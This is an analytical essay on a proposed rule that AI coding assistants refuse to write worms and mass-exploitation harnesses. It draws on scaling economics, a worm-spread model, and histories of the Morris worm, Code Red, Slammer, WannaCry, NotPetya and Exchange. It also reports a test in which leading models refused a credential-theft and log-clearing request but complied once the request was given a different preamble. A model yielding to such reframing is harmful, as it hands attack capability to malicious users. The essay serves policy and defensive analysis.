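# Self-propagation and mass-exploitation automation as a bright line for AI coding assistants

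## What is the proposed line, and what terms does it rest on?

An AI coding assistant is an AI model that writes code on request and, when it works as an agent, also runs commands and tools. Programmers use these assistants to build software, and security staff use them to find and fix weaknesses, but the same skills can help people break into computers. One proposal for limiting such break-ins is a bright line, a rule that applies whenever a few observable facts are present, without weighing each case.

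Under the proposed line, an AI coding assistant should refuse to write or run two kinds of code. The self-propagation clause covers code that spreads itself from machine to machine, and the mass-exploitation clause covers code that finds and breaks into many systems without their owners' permission. Both clauses concern attacks whose reach can grow much faster than the attacker's effort. They apply regardless of how ingenious the code is or what reason the user gives for wanting it.

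### From a flaw to a worm

A small manufacturer might have internet-connected file-storage boxes in fifty thousand offices, all with a programming mistake that lets a stranger bypass the password by sending one kind of malformed request. This mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not allow. It may exist for years without harming anyone.

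A researcher notices the flaw and writes a few lines of code that get her into her own box and print a harmless message. Code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control is an *exploit*. Hers is the most modest kind, a *proof of concept*, which shows that the flaw is real and has no features for use in an attack. She sends it to the manufacturer, whose engineers need it to confirm the problem and check their patch. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or from the patch itself.

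A proof of concept is often fragile. It may work on the researcher's device but only crash another model. To use the flaw in practice, someone has to make the exploit reliable across versions and add a *payload*, which is what the malicious code does once it has access to a machine, such as copying files or encrypting them for ransom. A person still has to pick each target. Companies hire penetration testers to attack them with similar tools under *authorisation*, which is permission from a system's owner to test it, usually with a written list of what the testers may touch.

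An attacker can go from breaking into one computer to breaking into fifty thousand in two ways. The first is to write an *exploitation harness*, software that automates choosing targets, running exploits and recording results across many systems. With a harness, he can carry out *mass exploitation*, which means using one or a few exploits against many systems that he picks because they are vulnerable, not because of who owns them. The harness runs on machines he controls, so the new break-ins stop if somebody shuts those machines down.

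*Self-propagation* means that code places and starts a working copy of itself on further machines without a person choosing each one. A program that does this over a network is a *worm*. Each machine the worm enters starts searching for more, so the worm keeps spreading even if its author switches off his own computer.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe a similar escalation in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, using four versions of one request. In the first, a user asks an assistant to check a private codebase for syntax errors. The second asks it to look for common vulnerabilities, and the third also asks it to write an exploit for any it finds. In the fourth, the assistant must also find targets on the internet and run the exploit against them. Linder and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, rate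 the contribution to an attack in these four versions as nil, minimal, meaningful, and full or nearly full. The mass-exploitation clause would prohibit only the fourth request, so an assistant could obey it and still write the exploit unless another rule prohibited that.

*Scanning* is probing many addresses to learn which systems are there and what they run, without breaking in. A scanner and a harness may both contact a million machines that belong to strangers, so the number of machines contacted doesn't distinguish them. The difference is that a scanner collects only what those machines give to any visitor, while a harness uses a flaw to get inside.

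A classic *virus* copies itself into other files and reaches a new machine when someone passes along an infected file and opens it there. As with a worm, nobody chooses the next victim. But a person has to start the copying, even if unwittingly, so on a strict reading the self-propagation clause doesn't cover viruses. The rule would need to state explicitly whether they are included.

A *botnet* is a group of compromised machines controlled by one operator. Attackers can build one with worms, harnesses, or emails with malicious attachments. A worm can also wipe every disk it reaches without building a botnet. The proposed line covers self-propagation and mass exploitation. Software for controlling machines that an attacker has already compromised would need a separate rule.

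### How an assistant comes to refuse

Linder and colleagues describe how developers usually train a model to refuse. The developer writes a detailed policy, people and models produce training examples from it, and the developer uses those examples to train the model to refuse or flag requests. This training does not guarantee consistent behaviour. In one test, three leading models refused a request to search cloud storage for passwords, copy the files and clear the logs, then complied when the same request came with a different preamble.

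Developers therefore add further safeguards, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes that company's. *Classifiers*, separate models that label requests or outputs so that the developer can block or review some of them, run alongside the conversation. When one detects a likely attempt to produce malware, Anthropic can give the main model extra instructions to steer its reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. The company may warn or ban users who keep breaking its policy. It also condenses many exchanges into summaries to catch misuse that looks innocent one message at a time.

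Some developers run *verified access* programmes, which relax cyber safeguards for users whose identity and work the developer has checked. Members of one such programme, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, must still follow the full usage policy.

Even a sharp rule tends to become less precise when it is applied through these layers. Classifiers make mistakes, and their developers have to decide which kind they prefer. For the model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block some harmless requests as a "safety margin" against missing dangerous ones, and made that margin wider than for earlier models. Security staff who work near a bright line may therefore have requests refused even when those requests fall well short of it.

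### Rules, standards and places to stop

Lawyers have long argued over whether to govern by rules or by standards. "Do not exceed 100 kilometres an hour" is a rule, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard, and somebody has to decide afterwards what it required. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) compares their costs. Rules typically cost more to make, because the lawmaker has to work out their content before anyone acts. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding what to do and for the judge who later rules on it. Kaplow adds that people who can cheaply work out what a rule means for them are more likely to follow it.

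For coding assistants, this favours a rule wherever the same question keeps coming up, since the developer only has to draft it once. A model can apply a standard in seconds for very little money, so the main drawback of a standard is inconsistency, as with the two preambles. A rule also helps users plan, since a penetration tester who knows that an assistant will never write a worm can design the job without one.

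Kaplow distinguishes whether lawmakers set a law's content in advance from whether the law is simple or complicated. A tax code, for example, consists of rules set in advance but is complicated. The term "bright line" combines the two properties, since it means a rule that is also simple. Much of the mismatch between the conduct a bright line covers and the conduct it should cover comes from that simplicity. It will catch some conduct it should spare, such as a researcher's worm on a sealed laboratory network, and miss some it should catch, such as a slow, careful break-in at a single hospital.

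In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to set out how its models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith grant that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. But they object that rules fail to anticipate every situation and work badly when a model follows them rigidly where they no longer serve their goal. They generally prefer judgement, and would use firm rules mostly where errors are very serious, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Shany (2026), in *Evaluating the New Constitution*, notes that the document contains both "hard constraints" and considerations for the model to weigh.

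*The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), is about bargaining and limited war, and it offers an explanation of why a rule would be harder to argue with. Parties who must settle somewhere tend to settle on a *focal point*, an outcome that stands out from its neighbours, because each can expect the other to expect it. Retreating troops can make a stand at a river. A negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold there, whereas one who comes down to 49 looks likely to keep conceding. The place to stop may be arbitrary, but a party can defend it by pointing out that there is no other obvious place.

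One of Schelling's examples is the restraint over poison gas in the Second World War, which he attributes to a largely tacit agreement. The restraint was incomplete, since Japan used gas in China, but his point is that "no gas" was a limit that needed no explaining. Allowing "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and under what circumstances, and the possible answers would have differed only by degree. Schelling was writing about adversaries who often cannot talk, while a user can talk to an assistant for as long as they like. But he thought focal points still influence people who negotiate openly, and an assistant needs one in a long conversation because a user who has obtained a tool for three test machines can ask for ten, then for a whole address range, without any single step looking like the one to refuse.

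By this measure, the self-propagation clause is stronger than the mass-exploitation clause. Code either starts copies of itself on further machines or it does not, so "no self-propagation" has much of the simplicity of "no gas". "Many systems" is a quantity and has the same problem as "some gas", since ten systems could be a small office and a thousand could be one large firm testing its own network. The mass-exploitation clause is stronger if it rests on how the code gets its targets, because a list of systems approved by their owners differs in kind from whatever answers a scan. But approval happens outside the conversation, and, as Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge, the model typically cannot verify what users tell it about themselves.

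### Four tests for the line

An assistant talks to many people, so how it answers a given request works as a policy. Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining that 1,000 users send the same message, then asking which reply would be best across all of them. They write that some tasks may be so dangerous that the assistant should decline even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the result to do harm.

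Let *p* be the share of askers who would do harm, *H* the extra harm the reply would let each of them do, and *B* the benefit to each honest asker. If only total harm and total benefit count, refusing is the better policy when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. If one asker in 1,000 would do harm, *H* has to be more than 999 times *B*. It is far smaller than that for most programming requests, but it might be that large for a working worm. Nobody can estimate these numbers with confidence, which is one reason to want a rule, but the comparison shows what a rule has to get right. Four tests follow.

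*Does the rule catch severe harm?* This question concerns the size of *H*. Linder and colleagues include scalability as a factor in what they call offensive risk, along with the kind of harm, its likely and extreme extent, how soon it arrives, whether anyone can reverse it, and how likely defenders are to detect it. They would weigh all of these factors together, whereas a bright line based on scale makes scalability decisive. That is defensible only if most of the worst cases are scalable.

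*Does it spare legitimate work?* This depends on *B* and on how many honest people are asking. Linder and colleagues measure this by how much a request could improve somebody's defences and how often legitimate users make it. They admit that experts' labels for frequency are highly subjective and recommend using collected data instead.

*Can the assistant recognise the case from what it sees?* Linder and colleagues told their experts to ignore stated intent and judge the technical substance, and the experts disagreed only slightly about how much of an attack a given reply would perform. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026), five AI models sorted 3,133 prompts into requests for executable code and requests for security knowledge. The paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.876, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That looks too high, because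 the paper also reports that the models were unanimous on only 69.3 per cent of prompts. Even if they split four to one on every other prompt, the usual formula gives at most about 0.75. Agreement at that level would still be good, but the models only had to tell code from knowledge, not an exploit for one machine from an exploit for thousands. An attacker can also split a job into small, separate requests, none of which shows the whole.

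The *H* in the comparison is added harm, so it depends on *uplift*, which is what an AI system adds to what a person could already do with other tools. Linder and colleagues allow for this when they rate the technical expertise in a reply, since a simple answer may give a user little more than an internet search would. If an attacker can download a harness in a minute, an assistant that refuses to write one delays him by only that minute, and it delays an honest tester just as long. The uplift is larger when the attacker has a reliable exploit but lacks the skill to spread it.

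## What makes an attack scale?

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) classifies for-profit attacks on computers by how their cost grows with the number of targets. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, wanted to explain why most internet users never experience most attacks, although many of them neglect basic precautions. C(N) is the cost of attacking N targets. In a non-scalable attack, each target takes separate effort, so doubling the number of targets doubles the cost, or C(2N) = 2C(N). In a *scalable attack*, the total cost grows more slowly than the number of targets, so C(2N) < 2C(N).

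The two can differ widely in how many people they reach. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. Herley assumes that the spammer broke even, so its costs were also $2,800. He then imagines a rival who spends an hour on each victim and values her time at the minimum wage, and who can therefore reach only 386 people for the same amount.

The attacker's reward is the number of targets, N, times the share who succumb, times the average amount he gets from each victim, so it grows in proportion to N. If his costs grow more slowly, each extra target makes the attack more profitable. In that case "you attack everyone as often as possible", Herley told a workshop, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

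Choosing victims individually would make these attacks unprofitable. In one phishing experiment, personalised emails fooled 72 per cent of recipients and generic ones only 16 per cent. But Herley calculates that a spammer could afford less than $0.00002 extra per email for an improvement of that size, which is too little to pay a person to work on each one. The same applies to break-ins. Software can test a machine for a particular flaw at almost no cost, but finding out who owns the machine and what it holds often takes a person. So an attacker working at scale targets whoever is vulnerable, including people with nothing worth stealing.

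This definition covers much more than the proposed line. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, counts phishing and spam as scalable alongside viruses and worms, which is why the line needs its two narrower terms. He also argues that scalable attacks are a minority of attack types, since any step that takes human effort for each target makes the cost grow in proportion to the number of targets. Scalable attacks are also conspicuous, and the access they gain is hard to turn into money. He cites a market price of $100 to $180 for a thousand compromised machines. The low price limits the attacker's profit but not the damage, since someone who earns 10 to 18 cents from a machine may leave its owner with a day of repairs. Herley's analysis also deals only with crime for money, and an attacker who wants to wipe disks doesn't need to sell access to them.

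### Constant rates and epidemics

Harnesses and worms both fit Herley's definition, but they grow differently. A harness works at a roughly constant rate that depends on how many computers and connections its operator has, so doubling the rate takes about twice as many. A worm's rate rises with every machine it infects.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled this using data from Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Their equation is

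da/dt = K a(1 − a)

Here *a* is the proportion of vulnerable machines that the worm has compromised, *t* is the time in hours, and da/dt is the rate at which *a* grows. *K* is the initial compromise rate, the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and compromises per hour while nearly all the others are still clean.

The equation follows from counting. If there are N vulnerable machines, the worm is running on Na of them. Each would compromise K more per hour, but a proportion *a* of the vulnerable machines it finds already have the worm, so only K(1 − a) are new. Multiplying the two gives Na × K(1 − a) new infections an hour, and dividing by N gives the equation. Its solution is the S-shaped logistic curve that also describes epidemics in a closed population:

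a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

T is when the worm has infected half the machines. Its growth is almost purely exponential until well before T, and few machines are left to infect well after T.

To keep the model this simple, Staniford and colleagues assume that nobody patches or disconnects a machine during the outbreak, that each copy picks addresses at random, that K is the same everywhere, and that no firewalls block probes. None of these assumptions is quite true of the internet. K also depends on both how fast each copy searches and how common the flaw is, because a random probe hits a popular product more often than a rare one.

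### An example with 100,000 machines

Suppose that 100,000 machines share a flaw and that nobody fixes any of them during the attack. One attacker has a harness that compromises 10,000 an hour. Another releases a worm on a single machine, with K = 1.8 an hour, the value that Staniford and colleagues fitted to Code Red's first large outbreak. The model gives these totals:

| Hours since the start | Machines compromised by the harness | Machines compromised by the worm |
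|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 6 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 220 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 7,500 |
| 6.4 | 64,000 | 50,000 |
| 7.6 | 76,000 | 90,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 99,800 |

The harness is far ahead for most of the day. The worm overtakes it just before the seventh hour, and by the tenth hour the totals are nearly equal. If only the number of victims mattered, there would be little reason to prefer one attack to the other.

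The worm scales differently from the harness because it uses its victims' computers to find and compromise new ones. Its author supplies one machine, but at the halfway point 50,000 infected computers are compromising others at a rate of 45,000 an hour, four and a half times the harness's rate. The worm also spreads faster when more computers are vulnerable. With 200,000 vulnerable machines on the same internet, each random probe would be twice as likely to succeed, so K would be 3.6 and the worm would hold half of them after 3.4 hours. The harness, still compromising 10,000 an hour, would need twenty hours to reach them all.

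Shutting down the harness after three hours would stop the count at 30,000. The worm is running on only 220 machines by then, but switching off the one it started from would delay its spread by only about nine seconds. Even if defenders cleaned half of the 220, they would delay it by just 23 minutes, the time the worm takes to double.

### Code Red and Slammer

Two versions of the Code Red worm show how much a worm's growth depends on how it chooses targets. The first, which appeared on 12 July 2001, had a bug that started the random number generator from the same value on every machine, so all the copies tried the same addresses in the same order. They mostly reached machines that were already infected or couldn't be infected. Staniford and colleagues describe its spread as linear, and it never compromised many machines. A version with the bug corrected began to spread on 19 July. *Code-Red*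 (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) reports more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours, with a peak of over 2,000 new ones a minute. The model gives a similar peak, about 2,400 a minute, using the paper's estimate of 1.6 an hour for K.

This history suggests that an assistant's rule should depend on what the code does rather than on a forecast of how far it will spread. The self-propagation clause covers both versions of the worm. Anyone judging the first version by its reach would have called it a nuisance, but a small fix to its random number generator turned it into an epidemic.

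The victims fit Herley's argument. Moore, Shannon and Brown found many home and small-business machines among them. Infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening, so the researchers inferred that many of the machines were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. The worm also crashed printers and routers that it could not infect.

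Code Red was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC at the end of 19 July. But it stayed active until 1 August on some computers that had the wrong date, and on that day its schedule allowed it to spread again. It reached about 275,000 addresses that day. Restarting a machine removed the worm but not the flaw it exploited, so many machines were reinfected, some while their owners were installing the patch.

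These measurements are less exact than they look. Moore, Shannon and Brown counted an address as infected if it sent at least two probes to non-existent machines on networks they monitored. This works well enough over a day, but over two weeks in August they saw two million addresses and never more than 143,000 active in the same ten minutes, largely because internet providers keep reassigning addresses. Estimates of K are also rough. Staniford and colleagues estimated K at 0.7 for 1 August and inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers since July. But when Moore, Shannon and Brown checked a daily sample of the machines infected in July, they found that only about 32 per cent had been patched just before the worm returned, and that the figure rose to 64 per cent only afterwards.

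The cost is even more doubtful, and the dollar estimate is much weaker evidence than the infection counts. Moore, Shannon and Brown cite a figure of $2.6 billion for Code Red and a later, unrelated worm that used the same flaw. But *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001), the first report on the outbreak, concluded that Code Red did no significant damage to the machines it infected, and Herley warns that widely circulated estimates of cybercrime losses have proved wrong by orders of magnitude.

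Slammer, which struck Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, spread far faster than Code Red. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take one second. They put Code Red's at about 37 minutes, although a K of 1.8 implies 23. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. At its early pace, it would have taken less than two and a half minutes. But its probes, which reached 55 million a second after about three minutes, clogged networks and slowed its spread. The simple model leaves out this congestion.

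The worm carried no malicious payload, but its traffic alone cut off many sites and led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. A rule that covered only what code does to a machine after entering it would have missed most of this harm. Administrators reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and many were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but did not limit the infection, which was almost complete before the first filters went up.

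Speed also widened the range of software that a worm could exploit. Security staff had thought that software running on fewer than about 20,000 online machines was fairly safe, because a random probe would rarely hit one. Moore, Paxson and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect that many machines in under an hour.

### How much time defenders have

Microsoft released patches for both flaws before the worms appeared, 16 days before the first version of Code Red and about six months before Slammer. Attackers now often start sooner. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's threat researchers put the mean time from a patch's release to exploitation at 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. A negative number means that exploitation began before the patch was available.

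This figure is a mean, so a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull it down, and it leaves out the many flaws that nobody exploits. It also dates only the first known attack, which may have had a handful of victims, so it gives little indication of when mass exploitation starts. In 2025, for example, at least two groups of attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch, and three more joined in after it. The estimate appears in the annual report of Mandiant (2026), a Google-owned security firm, which bases the report's metrics on its own investigations of targeted attacks, not on a survey of the whole internet.

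Rapid7 (2026), another security company, measures the median time between a vulnerability's publication and its addition to a list of flaws known to be under attack, maintained by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. That median fell in 2025. The interval ends later than the one Google measures because CISA adds a flaw only once it has evidence of exploitation. Rapid7 also counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

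Patching has become slower. The median time to patch a vulnerability fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's coverage of the yearly breach report from the telecoms company Verizon. Verizon starts counting when an organisation detects the flaw on its systems, so the delay since publication may be longer. Across more than 13,000 organisations, only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list were fully fixed in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, so the 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished patching. The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion patching records for the study, according to Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that, in the same edition, exploiting vulnerabilities overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network for the first time in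 the report's 19 years.

The 43-day delay is a little over 1,000 hours, so it hardly matters whether an attacker needs the harness's ten hours or the worm's eight. Even a harness a hundred times slower, at 100 machines an hour, would get through all 100,000 in 42 days if none were patched in the meantime, and through a large part of them if half were. Someone breaking in by hand, at one machine an hour for eight hours a day, would get through 344 in 43 days. So most of the gain in reach comes from removing the person who handles each target, which a harness does as well as a worm. Self-propagation does more to make the attack hard for anyone to stop, including its author, than to increase the number of victims.

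## What did the Morris worm, WannaCry and the Exchange attacks show?

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers used mainly by researchers. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal against conviction, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how weak the network's security was. He had designed the worm to spread widely while using too little computing time to be noticed, but within hours he was trying to stop it.

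### One copy in seven

Several copies on one machine would slow the machine and make the worm easier to detect, so each new copy checked whether another was already there. Morris worried that programmers would defeat this check by making their computers always report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He also expected surplus copies to disappear when people shut their computers down, which they typically did every week or two.

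Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would reach machines it had already infected. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) notes that one machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell computers between midnight and 7.30 in the morning. If every attempt had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule alone would have left that machine running about 32 copies.

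Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, thought this design choice was probably the main cause of the overloading. In his reading of the code, which differs slightly from the court's description, one copy in seven never checked for others. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), members of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team that analysed the worm, found in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that the check was also faulty. Copies that arrived within a few seconds of each other could all survive it, and on a slow machine it could time out. Even a copy that was set to quit kept guessing passwords for a while. More copies therefore survived on an overloaded machine, which overloaded it further. The machine probably also attacked others faster, which the simple epidemic model does not allow for.

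At the University of Utah, the average number of processes waiting to run on one machine rose to 100, when fewer than ten was normal. Other machines crashed.

Morris contacted a friend at Harvard, who at 3.34 the next morning posted an anonymous message explaining how to block the worm. The network was clogged, and many sites had turned off their mail because the worm was using it to get in. Eichin and Rochlis reproduce the message's routing record, which shows it reached MIT about 50 hours later, on Saturday morning. Most sites had got rid of the worm by Friday evening, according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere had worked out the fixes themselves.

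The Morris worm did not destroy or alter any files. As with Slammer, the harm came from the spreading itself. Victims lost computing time, and their staff spent days getting machines running again. Spafford found no code written to damage computers, and none that would ever stop the worm from spreading. Experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files, or changed them for weeks without anyone noticing.

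### Where the figure of 6,000 machines came from

The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers. It goes back to a television interview on the evening of 3 November, in which two MIT officials said that the internet had 60,000 machines and that the worm might have infected 10 per cent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10 per cent "a pure guess". Some reporters explained that they had applied that percentage to the whole internet, but many just said the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

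GAO points out that other sites did not necessarily have the same proportion of vulnerable machines as MIT, and that nobody had made an official count. It still wrote in its summary that the worm "reportedly" infected up to 6,000 machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford estimated that the worm infected less than 5 per cent of the machines on the network, which also implies fewer than 3,000, but he doesn't explain how he reached that figure. The bottom of the Harvard range may be too low. Eichin and Rochlis pass on a message from Stanford saying that the worm reached most of the campus's Unix machines, of which there were apparently about 2,500. That would mean more than 1,250 infections at one university.

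Estimates of the cost are even less reliable. The same Harvard researcher suggested a total between $100,000 and $10 million, but two government laboratories, NASA Ames and Lawrence Livermore, estimated their own losses at $72,500 and $100,000, which together exceed his minimum. The court heard that costs at each site ranged from $200 to more than $53,000. The case is good evidence that a capable programmer can lose control of a worm he means to keep quiet, but the estimates give poor support for any particular number in a calculation of harm.

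### An early decision about what to publish

By Friday morning the MIT team had turned the worm back into readable source code. They thought people should know how the worm worked, so they published a detailed description of its routines. But they kept the code private, because somebody could add a destructive line or two, recompile it and release it before sites had fixed the flaws. Writing a new worm from the description would take much more knowledge than altering the code.

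This is close to the line now proposed for coding assistants, which would allow explanation but not working self-propagating code. The MIT team did not treat its restriction as permanent. Jerry Saltzer, an MIT professor, argued for publishing the code eventually, and Eichin and Rochlis say they might do so once sites have had time to install the fixes. A coding assistant can't wait in the same way, because someone who asks for a worm may want it for a flaw that nobody has patched.

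The team also cared about how much a file would add to what people already had. When a programmer at Purdue released a rougher, machine-level version of the worm, the US government's National Computer Security Center pressed the university until it deleted the file. Eichin and Rochlis thought the center was worried about the wrong thing, because any infected site could produce the same file with little effort. Cornell's inquiry concluded that many students could have written the worm, particularly if they already knew about the flaws it used.

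### What the court said about intent

A jury convicted Morris under a federal law that punished anyone who intentionally gained access to certain computers without authorisation and thereby damaged information or kept others from using it, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that the government also had to prove he intended to cause the loss, but the Second Circuit disagreed. The 1984 version of the offence had required knowledge for both the access and the damage. When Congress rewrote it in 1986, it put "intentionally" only before the access, and the judges concluded that the word applied only to the access.

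Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authorised access, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court answered that he had exploited flaws in the mail and user-lookup programs rather than using them as intended, and had designed the worm to reach computers where he had no account. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

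The ruling interprets one statute, which Congress has since amended to distinguish between people who mean to cause damage, people who are reckless about it and people who are neither. But the court's reasoning helps explain why a rule might ignore what a user says they hope will happen. Morris deliberately sent a program into other people's computers, and he was liable for what followed even if he had hoped for something milder. The self-propagation clause is broader than the statute was, since it also covers a researcher's worm that stays on a sealed network and never enters anyone else's computer.

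People who studied the case closely could not agree on Morris's motive. Spafford, writing before Morris had explained himself, thought no one could infer it from the code. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that Cornell's commission accused Morris of "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences, but also suggested that he might have had no explicit purpose. An AI coding assistant would have far less evidence of a user's motive than Spafford or the commission had of Morris's.

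### EternalBlue and WannaCry

In 2017 several very different attacks used one exploit, EternalBlue. It used a flaw in Windows file sharing to run code on another computer without a password or any action by its user. The US National Security Agency reportedly built it and, according to *The Washington Post*, used it in secret for more than five years before warning Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April.

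Four weeks later, on 12 May, somebody released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread. Its payload encrypted the files on each machine and demanded a ransom. The National Audit Office, which examines British government spending for Parliament, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

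Britain's National Health Service (NHS) suffered badly, although the audit office says it was not the specific target. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. that day. The attack disrupted at least 81 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, and led to an estimated 19,494 cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *Health Department told to 'get its act together' after NHS hack report*. NHS England identified 6,912 of these cancellations and estimated the rest from the usual number of follow-up appointments. Some of the disrupted trusts had no infected machines but shut down systems as a precaution, much as many sites had disconnected themselves in 1988.

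The patch would have prevented the infections. *The National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack*, an analysis by the law firm Penningtons, notes that every infected NHS organisation was running Windows systems that were unpatched or no longer supported by Microsoft. The National Audit Office found that the health service's digital agency had sent critical alerts about patching in March and April. The government had told trusts in 2014 to plan their move away from old software such as Windows XP.

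Each copy of WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut itself down if it got an answer. Its creators probably did not intend this as a way to stop the worm. On the evening of 12 May, a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address to track the infections, and only afterwards learned that he had stopped the worm from spreading. This did nothing for files that were already encrypted. Altered versions soon appeared, and in August 2018 one of them stopped production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

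### Did the worm make the difference?

EternalBlue looks like a natural experiment. Spies used the exploit for years without the public knowing, and then the WannaCry worm used it to infect 200,000 computers in a few days. On this view, only the delivery changed, so self-propagation must account for the damage.

But other things changed too. The leak gave the exploit to people with different aims from the agency's, and they added a payload that locked files instead of copying them. The patch, however, came out two months before WannaCry, so fewer machines were vulnerable to the worm than had been to the agency. Nobody outside the agency knows how many computers the agency broke into, so its total can't be compared with WannaCry's.

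The less famous Adylkuzz attack makes a better comparison with WannaCry. By early May 2017, and perhaps from late April, criminals were using EternalBlue to install Adylkuzz, which mines cryptocurrency on victims' computers. The security company Proofpoint, which discovered it, found that the operators were scanning the internet from rented servers and breaking into whatever they could, which is mass exploitation without a worm. They used the same leaked exploit as WannaCry and attacked largely the same unpatched machines in the same few weeks.

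Proofpoint thought Adylkuzz might have infected more computers than WannaCry, possibly hundreds of thousands. This early estimate deserves some caution, but if it is roughly right, WannaCry's attackers didn't need self-propagation to reach as many victims as they did. Most people never heard of Adylkuzz because its payload only made computers slower. Much of the difference in harm between the two attacks therefore came from the payload, which neither clause of the proposed line covers.

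Self-propagation gave WannaCry speed and also let it attack computers that someone scanning from the internet could not reach. Many organisations keep most of their computers behind a firewall, but once a worm gets past it, the worm can attack neighbouring machines from inside. This matters a great deal for a hospital, where one exposed computer may share a network with hundreds that are not exposed.

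### NotPetya

NotPetya, which appeared on 27 June 2017, spread mostly inside networks. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a program that many businesses used to file their Ukrainian taxes. It then spread through EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit, and by using passwords collected from infected machines, which let it into computers that already had Microsoft's patch. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid had no real prospect of recovering their data.

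The choice of M.E.Doc suggests that Ukraine was the target, and most of the infected machines were there. But foreign companies also used the software in their Ukrainian offices, which were connected to their networks in other countries. The Danish shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million. NotPetya also reached the American drug company Merck and the Russian oil company Rosneft, even though the United States and Britain attribute the operation to the Russian military. The attackers may not have foreseen how far it would spread, or they may not have cared.

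The usual estimate of the total damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired*, but no full account of the calculation is public, so the figure can't be verified. A 2020 US indictment of six Russian officers gives a firmer figure of nearly $1 billion, which covers only three victims.

NotPetya is a stronger case for the self-propagation clause than WannaCry, because its creators took some care over where it would start and still could not confine it to their intended victims. They chose an entry point that led mostly to businesses in one country, but each copy then selected new targets automatically from whatever it found on the network.

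### Exchange

Microsoft Exchange is email software that many organisations run on their own servers. By early January 2021, attackers were using previously unknown flaws in it to steal mail. The main flaws, which researchers later named ProxyLogon, together let an outsider take over a server without a password. When Microsoft released patches on 2 March, it attributed the attacks to a group it calls Hafnium, which it believes is state-sponsored and operates from China. It described the attacks as limited and targeted.

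By then this description was already out of date. The Slovak security company ESET saw several other groups using the flaws from 28 February onwards. The patch didn't exist yet, so they can't have worked out the exploit from it, and how they got it remains unclear. In the days after the patch was released, many more attackers scanned for unpatched servers and broke into them in bulk. About a week later, when mass exploitation was already well under way, a researcher published a proof of concept, which the code-hosting site GitHub took down.

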